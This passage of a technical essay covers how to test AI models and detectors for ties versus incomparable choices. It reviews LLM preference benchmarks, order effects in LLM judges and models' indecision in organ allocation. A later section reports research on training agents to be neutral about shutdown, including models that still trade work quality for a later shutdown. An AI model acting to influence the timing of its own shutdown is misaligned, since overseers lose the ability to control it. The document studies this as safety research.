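The most detailed evidence concerns how models reason about another person's preferences rather than their own. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026; not the philosopher Wang) described a person's preferences to four models and asked what followed from them. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B each answered 30 questions of each type.

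In one task, the prompt listed 50, 80 or 150 comparisons among 100 items, drawn at random but consistent with a hidden ranking. Two items are comparable if a chain of stated comparisons leads from one to the other. For example, given "E over A", "A over D" and "B over D", E is better than D because the first two comparisons form a chain. No chain connects A and B in either direction, so the correct answer for that pair is that the statements do not determine which is better.

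The researchers asked some questions in a free format and others as multiple choice, with an option for not having enough information to decide. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 150 stated comparisons and, for comparable pairs, a chain length of nine.

| Model | Comparable, free | Comparable, multiple choice | Incomparable, free | Incomparable, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
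| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 10 | 97 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

With multiple choice, the models gave every "undetermined" answer they had missed in the free format, but they also gave false ones. A model that always answered "not enough information" would average 50 per cent across the two kinds of pair. Gemini averaged 100 per cent and Claude 67, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 55. These last two mainly had trouble finding long chains in a crowded list, since both were always right in the free format when the chain length was three. Testers should therefore keep the chains short when checking whether a model recognises missing preferences.

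When Claude wrongly named a winner in the free format, it usually relied on how many other items each option beat or lost to. In 40 per cent of its wrong answers, Gemini acknowledged that no chain existed but named a winner anyway.

A second task gave the model a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles of those items the person preferred. One bundle is better than another if each item in the second can be paired with a different item from the first that the person likes at least as much. If someone ranks four dishes from first to fourth, the first and third together are better than the second and fourth. But the ranking does not determine whether the first and fourth are better than the second and third, because that depends on how much more the person likes one dish than another.

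The models got comparable bundles right almost every time, but recognised at most 20 per cent of the incomparable ones. They nearly always chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held more than 20. Rewriting the ranking as a story about someone choosing a meal made no difference to the two models tested.

Adding a multiple-choice option for "not enough information" did not solve this problem. GPT-5.2 never chose it for incomparable bundles, and GPT-OSS-120B chose it only 37 per cent of the time. A general warning against making assumptions raised GPT-5.2's score on incomparable bundles from 0 to 80 per cent, but lowered its score on comparable ones from 100 to 43 per cent. Worked examples helped only with the kind of gap they illustrated. On questions about an item the person had never ranked, examples about unranked items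 raised the other three models' scores from zero to between 83 and 97 per cent, but examples about bundles left them at zero.

Letting the models write and run code did not help with incomparable bundles either, because they built the same assumption into their programs. A developer who wants an agent to apply the unanimity rule should write the code for it rather than ask the agent to write it.

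The bundle results are more worrying for the robot because a description of routes A and B can give every score and still not settle which is better. In the first task, a missing chain is a visible gap in the information.

The benchmark also uses the same answer for unknown preferences and incomparable options. A person whose stated comparisons do not connect A and B may still prefer one of them, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell the two apart. A more basic limitation is that the benchmark tests reasoning about preferences given in the prompt, so a model could answer every question correctly and still follow an arbitrary rule when it makes its own choices.

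### Order effects in language-model judges

Developers often use language models to judge which of two texts is better. This is closer to an agent making its own choice. The simplest check is to swap the order of the texts, since order doesn't affect which one is better.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges, using summaries of similar length of 200 *Guardian* science articles. Each judge compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24 and 53 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary placed next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could shift their preference from the second summary to the first.

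Offering "equal" as an answer made the judges less consistent in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article placed first, GPT-5-mini originally reversed 27 per cent of its verdicts. With "equal" available, the results were:

| Outcome across the two orders | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same summary wins twice | 48% |
| Same position wins twice | 13% |
| "Equal" in one order only | 26% |
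| "Equal" in both orders | 13% |

A single "equal" answer is poor evidence of a tie, because twice as many pairs received it in only one order as in both. Adding the option also changed DeepSeek-V3.1's other answers. The model rarely chose "equal", but adding it raised the model's reversals from 53 to 70 per cent when the article came first.

Having the judges assess each summary in writing before comparing them worked better. They did this separately for consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The written assessments and the "equal" option together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. But the judges then called 51 to 67 per cent of pairs equal in both orders, and chose the same winner in both orders for only 9 to 29 per cent. No people rated the summaries, so some of these ties may be real differences that the judges missed.

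Disagreement was highest on informativeness, with a median of 43 per cent, and lowest on fluency, at 4 per cent. Two summaries of the same length can each include important facts that the other leaves out, so they may well be incomparable. The judges could not report this because they could only name a winner or answer "equal".

Order effects vary widely between models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, and between 25 and 76 per cent of verdicts failed to reverse properly when the answers were swapped. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the analysis counted 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons as affected by order. The model chose whichever text came second both times in 794 of these, and whichever came first both times in one.

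A reversed verdict alone does not show that two options are tied. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that judges' inconsistency and their disagreement with people both depend on how close the pair is. But Zarei and colleagues found that pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more similar in wording and meaning than pairs with consistent ones. Both can be true, because similar texts need not be equally good.

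Swapping also does not remove other biases. Before the researchers controlled for length, the longer summary won 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of an answer from a judge's preference for how it is presented. In its tests of 15 judges, the preference for longer answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most advanced ones, so a tester has to check each model.

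Scoring each option separately avoids the order effect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a judge that firmly prefers one of two answers but gives them nearly equal scores when it rates them separately. That mismatch is a reason to distrust the preference, but equal scores do not prove a tie. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each answer ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score, and different answers often received the same score.

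A more promising format lets a judge select every answer it considers reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove that one cannot recover these sets from single answers unless there is an option for each possible set. The later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges chosen for their agreement with people's single answers performed up to 31 per cent worse than judges chosen using the sets.

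For route choices, this format could distinguish a tie, where the judge accepts only "equal", from incomparability, where it accepts both "A is better" and "B is better". Accepting both matches Hájek and Rabinowicz's definition of incomparability, in which both rankings are permissible. However, it could also reflect uncertainty about which answer is right.

### Indecision about who gets a kidney

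Models may also fail to express indecision where people often do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, while the eight models with reported figures did so 0.2 to 6 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about indecision, because people can disagree with one another even if each is certain.

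A second experiment tested indecision by adding the option to flip a coin. People used it across most of the choices, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people. Other versions of the experiment replaced the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models rarely chose these options, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

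Training on human answers made models express indecision, but often about the wrong cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. None of the models expressed indecision before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 per cent of their undecided answers were on choices where the person was decisive. They also missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person was undecided.

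Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients but not the person whose answer the model was predicting. The best language model matched 66 per cent of people's answers, and a simple decision tree trained on the same data matched 64 per cent. The philosopher Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to label the choices people find hard, but doubts that this is feasible. These results support that doubt, although they come from one small dataset and models with at most 27 billion parameters.

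### Whether a language model faces a choice

Even if such labels became accurate, Wang would not count them as identifying a hard choice. Wang argues that a language model plays the part of a decision-maker by predicting what comes next in the text. If a user asks whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona and the model calls the choice hard, it is predicting how people talk. It does not itself want to save money or enjoy good seafood, so it is not comparing options that matter to it. For this reason, Wang's main examples are self-driving cars and organ allocation rather than chatbots.

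The behavioural reply is that a tester can judge an agent by what it does. If the firm's model sends the robot past a school, the children face the same danger whether or not the model is only playing a role. The tester can look for patterns in the model's choices without deciding whether it has objectives of its own.

Wang takes this reply seriously because language models increasingly act as agents, but he objects that existing behavioural studies do not test for incomparability. The studies he reviews that compare models with economic theories of choice assume that a model either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them, so they cannot show whether its preferences are complete. Other studies look at dilemmas in which two principles favour different options, but Wang points out that such a conflict shows only that neither option dominates the other.

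This is a good criticism of how those studies were designed. But Wang also claims that choices alone could never distinguish incomparability from a tie. That is too strong for language models too, because a tester can run the small-improvement test on them.

There is also evidence that a model's words are a poor guide to its choices. Hosseini and colleagues asked models to pick their preferred way of allocating goods or matching people, and used another model to infer from their reasoning which standard they were trying to meet. The chosen allocation often failed that standard, especially when the preferences included ties or were incomplete. A route planner could likewise write that neither of two routes is better and still choose the same one every time, so a tester should record both what it writes and which route it chooses.

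### A practical check

The following check combines order swaps, repeats, richer answers and small improvements. It suits language models because a tester can ask the same question many times in separate conversations, without earlier answers affecting later ones.

1. Describe A and B in the same format and at the same length. Ask about them 30 times in each order, and also swap their names, in case the model favours the one that comes first in the alphabet.
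2. Offer the same four kinds of answer as in the format recommended for people, and vary their order.
3. Ask about B and D in the same way, to check whether the model overuses the undecided answers.
4. Replace A with the improved route E. Compare E with B, and then with the original A, in both orders.
5. Give the agent the original pair as an ordinary job in a simulator, without a list of answers, and record which route it takes.

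The first four steps take 240 questions. The tester should keep the two orders separate when analysing the results. If p₁ is the share of answers that favour A when it comes first, and p₂ is the share when it comes second, then

average support for A = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

order effect = (p₁ − p₂) / 2

A model that always picks whichever route comes first averages 50 per cent, just like one that picks at random, but its order effect is 50 points instead of zero.

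A strong order effect can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the model must name a winner and follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with an advantage of 3 for whichever route comes first. If E leads B by 0.5, E wins 97 per cent of the time when it comes first and 8 per cent when it comes second, averaging 52 per cent. Without the order effect, E would win 62 per cent of the time. Detecting E's lead at two standard errors takes about 30 questions in each order without the effect, but about 180 with it. A tester who asked only 30 could miss this lead and mistake a tie between A and B for incomparability. It is therefore better to reduce the order effect first, for example by having the model assess each route in writing before it compares them.

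| A against B, in both orders | E against B | E against A | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same route wins | Not needed | Not needed | Clear preference |
| The same position wins | Unreliable | Unreliable | Order effect; change the layout and start again |
| "Equally good" | E wins | E wins | Tie |
| "Equally good" | No winner | E wins | Probably not a tie, despite the answer |
| "Neither is better" | No winner | E wins | Incomparable, or the model misses small differences between unlike routes |
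| "Neither is better" | E wins | E wins | Probably a tie, despite the answer |
| Any undecided answer | No winner | No winner | The model ignores the improvement; try a larger one |
| "I would need to know more" | Supply the information first | Supply the information first | Ignorance, if the information produces a winner or a tie |
| The winner varies within each order | E wins a little more often than A did | E always wins | The model's weights probably shift between runs |
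| The winner varies within each order | E wins a little more often than A did | E wins only slightly more than half the time | Noise |

If the agent answers "equally good" or "neither is better" in only one order of the options, the tester should treat the pair as unresolved and use the written assessment before asking again.

The model's choices in the simulator may contradict its answers. If it answers "neither is better" but takes A on every run, whichever route is presented first, it has a default that its answers do not reveal. The firm then cannot rely on the model to stop at a hard choice. The firm should ask the model for the comparison in a separate step and use ordinary code to stop the robot whenever the answer is "neither is better".

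## Testing the detector on cases with known answers

A developer can test a detector by constructing pairs that are tied or incomparable for a known reason, hiding that reason from the detector and counting how often the detector reports it correctly. The pairs have to be constructed because nobody has a list of pairs known to be incomparable.

Existing benchmarks cover parts of this task, but none appears to score ties and incomparability as separate answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes questions with several correct answers. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model that gave routes A and B the same score would pass whether they were tied or incomparable. The benchmark by Hosseini and colleagues has a single "undetermined" category, but it also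 matches each undetermined question with an answerable one, which is worth copying. The artificial test by Saravanan and colleagues also groups ties with incomparability.

*Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) uses separate labels for tied and incomparable papers in a student competition. It calculates one overall rating from the judges' scores and another from their rankings. Two papers are tied if they are equal on both ratings, and incomparable if each is higher on one rating. But nobody knows the correct labels for those papers, so the competition can't be used to measure how often the rule is right.

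### Planting the causes

The test set needs pairs for each cause below, plus pairs with a clear winner. The simulated operator accepts any weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6, unless the table gives a single weight.

| Planted cause | How to build the pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Give both routes the same scores, or different scores that are equal at the operator's single weight | A and A′; A and B at a weight of exactly 0.5 |
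| Incomparability | Make the winner change within the weight range | A and B |
| Noise | Make one route slightly better on every objective, and supply only 50 noisy runs of each | A and E |
| Ignorance | Take a pair with a clear winner and remove every run of one route from the training data | A and D, with D never driven |
| Miscalibration | Take a pair with a clear winner and distort the model's probabilities | B and D, with B's chance of winning cut from 95 to 55 per cent |
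| None | Make one route clearly better at every acceptable weight, and supply plenty of data | A and D, with many runs of each |

A and B appear twice because, if every planted tie had identical scores, a detector could pass by comparing the score vectors without using any information about the operator.

To generate incomparable pairs, the developer can choose the weight w at which the two routes score the same. If one route leads by a points on speed, it has to trail on safety by

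b = aw / (1 − w)

For example, a lead of 5 points and a weight of 0.45 require a deficit of about 4.1. Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 give incomparable pairs, while those outside this range give pairs with a clear winner. Some weights should be close to the ends of the range, such as 0.39 and 0.41, because testing only obvious cases would overstate the detector's accuracy.

To make predictions miscalibrated, the developer can apply temperature scaling in reverse, with a temperature of about 15. This leaves predictions of 50 per cent unchanged, so they should distort only pairs with a clear winner.

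Near-ties should be tested in a separate series. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) treats options as tied if their true utilities differ by less than a threshold, and repeats each experiment on the same data with thresholds of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Any change in the results therefore comes from the ties. At 0.10, about 37 per cent of sessions contained a tie, and one ranking score fell from 0.418 to 0.335. The experiment does not measure detection, because the simulated people told the method which options were tied, but a detector test can also vary the threshold while keeping the data the same.

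The simulated operators also need a rule for answering questions. The four-answer model in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* can generate "equal" and "incomparable" answers. If the detector uses the same model to interpret them, the test shows only that the fitting code works. A fairer test would generate answers with this model and interpret them with Flanigan and Si's, then swap the two models.

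### Sample sizes and the table of errors

With 400 pairs per cause, the 95 per cent margin of error on any share is at most 5 percentage points. Pairs with a clear winner need a larger sample, because they make up most real decisions and even a low false-flag rate would produce many false flags. With 2,000 of them, a false-flag rate of 2 per cent has a margin of about 0.6 points. The test set then has 4,000 pairs, and the developer needs a separate set for choosing thresholds.

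Variants of one pair should all go in the same set, whether training, validation or test. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds. They divided the original designs between the three sets before adding rotated and mirrored copies, so no agent was tested on a variant of a grid it had already seen. Two pairs of routes that differ only by a constant added to every score should likewise stay in the same set.

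A confusion matrix shows the results, with one row for each planted cause and one column for each reported cause. The figures below are invented, and each row adds up to 100 per cent.

| Planted cause | Tie | Incomparable | Noise | Ignorance | Miscalibration | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 50 | 40 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Incomparability | 10 | 80 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Noise | 15 | 15 | 55 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
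| Ignorance | 3 | 25 | 7 | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| Miscalibration | 10 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 94 |

This detector finds most incomparable pairs but also reports 40 per cent of ties as incomparable. The errors on ties suggest a fault in its small-improvement test, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

### Watching flags as the data grow

The developer can also test a detector by giving it more data in stages. The number of flags caused by noise or missing information should fall towards zero, while the number for ties and incomparable pairs should level off.

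As before, single runs have a standard deviation of 1 on each objective, with independent errors. The detector names a winner only if one route leads by at least two standard errors at both ends of the weight range. Otherwise, it raises a flag. The table gives the expected percentage of flagged trials.

| Pair | No runs | 50 runs of each | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
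| A and E | 100 | 93 | 78 | 27 | 0 |
| A and A′ | 100 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| A and B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The flag for A and D disappears almost immediately because A's lead is large and the detector only needed more data. The flag for A and E takes far longer to disappear because E is only slightly better. A and A′ stay flagged in 97 per cent of trials, since chance produces a false winner in about 3 per cent however many runs there are. This constant rate does not prove an exact tie, because 3,200 runs would have revealed a lead of 0.1, but a lead of 0.01 would take about a hundred times as many runs to detect.

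Small improvements then distinguish the two curves that level off. When E replaces A, it beats A′ in almost every trial with 3,200 runs. The comparison with B is still flagged every time, because B leads by 0.9 at a weight of 0.4 and E leads by 1.1 at 0.6. For an operator with a single weight of 0.5, the flag rate for A and B also levels off, at about 95 per cent, but E beats B.

Runs provide no information about the operator's weights, so the developer should draw a separate curve for the operator's answers. Suppose the operator's exact weight is 0.55, and a few answers place it between 0.45 and 0.65, so the detector flags A and B. Sixteen times as many answers should narrow the interval to between 0.525 and 0.575, where A always wins. If the operator instead accepts any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, the estimated ends settle near those values and the flag remains.

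*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes between pairs of AI models and found that pairs with an estimated preference margin of 0.1 or less needed on the order of thousands of judgements for a reliable result. This held whether the analysis dropped ties, split them or counted them against one model. Ties were most common in close pairs, so dropping them makes those pairs look easier to rank than they are.

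Miscalibration also produces a level curve. If a distortion keeps B's predicted chance of beating D near 55 per cent, neither more runs nor a slight improvement to B will change it much. The detector would then report incomparability even though B dominates D. Checking 20 such predictions against fresh answers would reveal the fault. About 19 would be right instead of the expected 11, and a calibrated model would get at least 19 right only about once in 9,000 tests. The developer should therefore check calibration before testing improvements.

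Another check needs no planted causes, so it also works on real decisions. *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data* (2024) explains that options form tied groups only if the relation "neither is better" is transitive. If a detector reports that A ties with B, B ties with E, and E beats A, at least one report is wrong. Small margins can add up, so if the detector ignores differences below 0.2, only a gap of at least 0.4 between A and E counts as a contradiction.

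### Agents trained to lack a preference

A detector has to work on the choices of trained agents as well as those of simulated operators, which are easy to build. A few trained agents have a gap deliberately built into their preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to be neutral about when they are shut down, in the hope that more advanced agents trained this way would not resist shutdown. The agent moves around a small grid, collects coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. It should choose at random between a short run and a long one, then collect the most valuable coins that the chosen length allows.

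The training groups runs in the same grid into a series and multiplies the reward for each coin by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where i is the number of the current run, N is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is 0.9. In the third run, after two long ones, this factor is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent cannot tell which run of the series it is in, so it cannot simply alternate, and its best policy is to choose each length equally often. The training also divides each coin's value by the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so that neither length pays better.

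In the main grid, the trained agents' choice of length had an entropy of 0.99 bits, compared with 0.20 bits for agents with an ordinary reward. The trained agents collected 90 per cent of the coins available for their chosen length, and the agents with an ordinary reward collected 94 per cent.

An entropy near one bit would also fit a tie, so Thornley and colleagues test small improvements. In one grid, agents always chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another grid, agents chose at random between the short run and the worse long run. A tie cannot explain this pattern, which is the same as that of E, A and B. However, each grid had its own agents, so no single agent made all three choices.

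Cullen and colleagues later trained single agents on many grids, which lets a tester offer all three choices to the same agent. In unfamiliar grids, the entropy of their choices was about 0.75 bits. They also trained language models to choose when to be shut down during a task, and at first reported 0.96 bits. An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* attributes part of the earlier language-model results to the order of the options. New experiments with four models and randomly ordered options gave 0.65 to 0.88 bits, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. With eight answers per question, a perfectly random chooser would average about 0.90. Keeping the order fixed lowered the estimates by at most 0.06, so most of the randomness did not come from the order of the options.

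The update also tested whether training had only added noise. In one test, the models could accept lower-quality work in exchange for a better chance of a later shutdown. Qwen3-14B did so in 71 per cent of answers after ordinary training and 45 per cent after the new training. Noise alone could have pulled the share towards 50 per cent, but not below it. The gap is still imperfect. In a similar test with larger gains, Gemma 4 12B made the trade in 93 per cent of answers, even after the new training. A developer should therefore measure an agent's choices before using that agent as a known case.

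These agents are useful for testing methods that rely on observed choices, such as small improvements and order swaps. They cannot test the unanimity rule, because their gap comes from a reward for variety rather than a range of weights. For example, a developer could adapt the reward to train a delivery robot that chooses at random between fast and safe routes but always takes the best route of each kind. The robot would prefer E to A and have no preference between B and either of them. But if only A and D were open, it would also choose at random between those two, even though A is better than D at every weight the operator accepts.

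Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this kind of neutrality makes agents perform worse. If a short run offers coins worth 2 and a long run offers coins worth 4, an ordinary agent collects 4 and a neutral one averages 3. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. This is a reason to be careful about deploying such agents, but they are just as useful for testing the detector.

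### How many flags will be right

A good result on the planted test can still mean that most flags are wrong in use. Suppose a robot faces 1,000 decisions, of which 40 are incomparable, 160 are unclear for other reasons and 800 have a clear winner. The 160 are split evenly between ties, noise, ignorance and miscalibration. The detector with the invented results above then reports incomparability as follows:

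| Decisions | Number | Share flagged as incomparable | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomparable | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Unclear for other reasons | 160 | 25% | 40 |
| Clear winner | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 88 |

Only 32 of the 88 flags (36 per cent) are correct. That share would be 75 per cent if the three groups were equally large, so the developer should report the rates for each row and recalculate the other figures for the expected mix of decisions.

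Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The detector makes 64 mistakes (8 missed incomparable pairs and 56 false flags), which gives it an accuracy of 93.6 per cent. A detector that never flagged a pair would have an accuracy of 96 per cent.

Based on the matrix, the most helpful improvement would be to report fewer ties as incomparable. Reducing the share of ties misreported this way from 40 to 5 per cent would raise the share of correct flags from 36 to 43 per cent and save the operator 14 interruptions. Catching all 40 incomparable pairs would raise the share of correct flags only to 42 per cent.

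### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose that missing an incomparable pair costs C, a needless interruption costs I, and the detector gives a pair a probability p of being incomparable. Staying silent has an expected cost of pC, and raising a flag has an expected cost of (1 − p)I. The detector should raise a flag if

p > I / (I + C)

C should be the harm that a correct flag prevents, minus the cost of the operator's time. If C is £18 and I is £2, the threshold is 10 per cent. Over the 1,000 decisions, the detector's mistakes would cost £256, compared with £720 for never asking the operator and £1,920 for always asking.

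The same counts can be used to work out when the detector is worth using. There are 56 false flags and 32 correct ones, so acting on the flags is worthwhile if missing an incomparable pair is more than 1.75 times as bad as a needless interruption. Of the 912 decisions without an incomparability flag, 8 involve incomparable options, so asking about all 912 as well would be worthwhile only if a missed pair were more than 113 times as bad as a needless interruption. A transplant committee might consider a missed pair that bad, but a delivery firm probably would not.

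The probability p has to reflect how often real decisions are incomparable. Suppose half the pairs in a test are incomparable and the detector gives one pair a probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 4 per cent of real decisions are incomparable, the prior odds are 1 to 24 instead of 1 to 1. The pair's odds become 4 to 24, a probability of about 14 per cent. That is still above the £2 and £18 threshold, but a developer who used uncorrected probabilities would flag far too many pairs.

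### One order of work

The earlier methods work best when you start with checks that take little effort and remove known sources of error before running the tests they would distort.

| Step | Stop if | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whose view the flag describes, and record the weights they accept | Only one option is available | Whether the stated range is correct |
| 2. Test for dominance, with an allowance for noise | One option dominates | Whether a trade-off is easy or hard |
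| 3. Compare the scores at both ends of the weight range | One option clearly wins at both ends | Whether the scores are accurate, and whether the range is really one unknown weight |
| 4. Check any learned model against fresh answers and recalibrate it | The corrected model gives a clear winner across the range | Why the remaining pairs have no winner |
| 5. Add runs and answers in stages | A winner emerges, or the options differ negligibly on every objective | Whether a level curve is a tie or incomparability |
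| 6. Improve each option in turn, using changes that the chooser notices | The improved option wins, which indicates a tie | Whether the chooser misses small differences between unlike options |
| 7. Ask people twice, with separate answers for "equal", "neither" and "need to know more" | The answers and follow-ups agree | Whether the pair is on a par, strictly incomparable or a matter of vague language |

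The pair (A, D) leaves the process at step 3, (A, E) and (A, A′) leave at step 5, and (A, B) reaches step 7. For a language model with no readable scores, the developer has to skip step 3 and should reduce order effects before step 6. The developer can also stop at any step where the probability of incomparability falls below the threshold at which further tests are likely to be worthwhile.

### What a perfect score cannot show

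A and B count as incomparable in the planted test only because the developer declared a weight range of 0.4 to 0.6. The test cannot show that this range matches anyone's values. If the operator's real range is 0.49 to 0.51, then in the rough model of randomly chosen routes, 1.3 per cent of pairs are incomparable under the real range and 12.6 per cent under the declared one. About nine in ten of the detector's incomparability flags would then be wrong, but it would still score perfectly on the planted test.

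A larger test set built from the same declared range would repeat any error in that range. The developer has to ask the operator about a sample of real pairs, including some that the detector did not flag, using the four-answer format. If the operator keeps naming the same winner for pairs that the detector reports as incomparable, the declared range is too wide.
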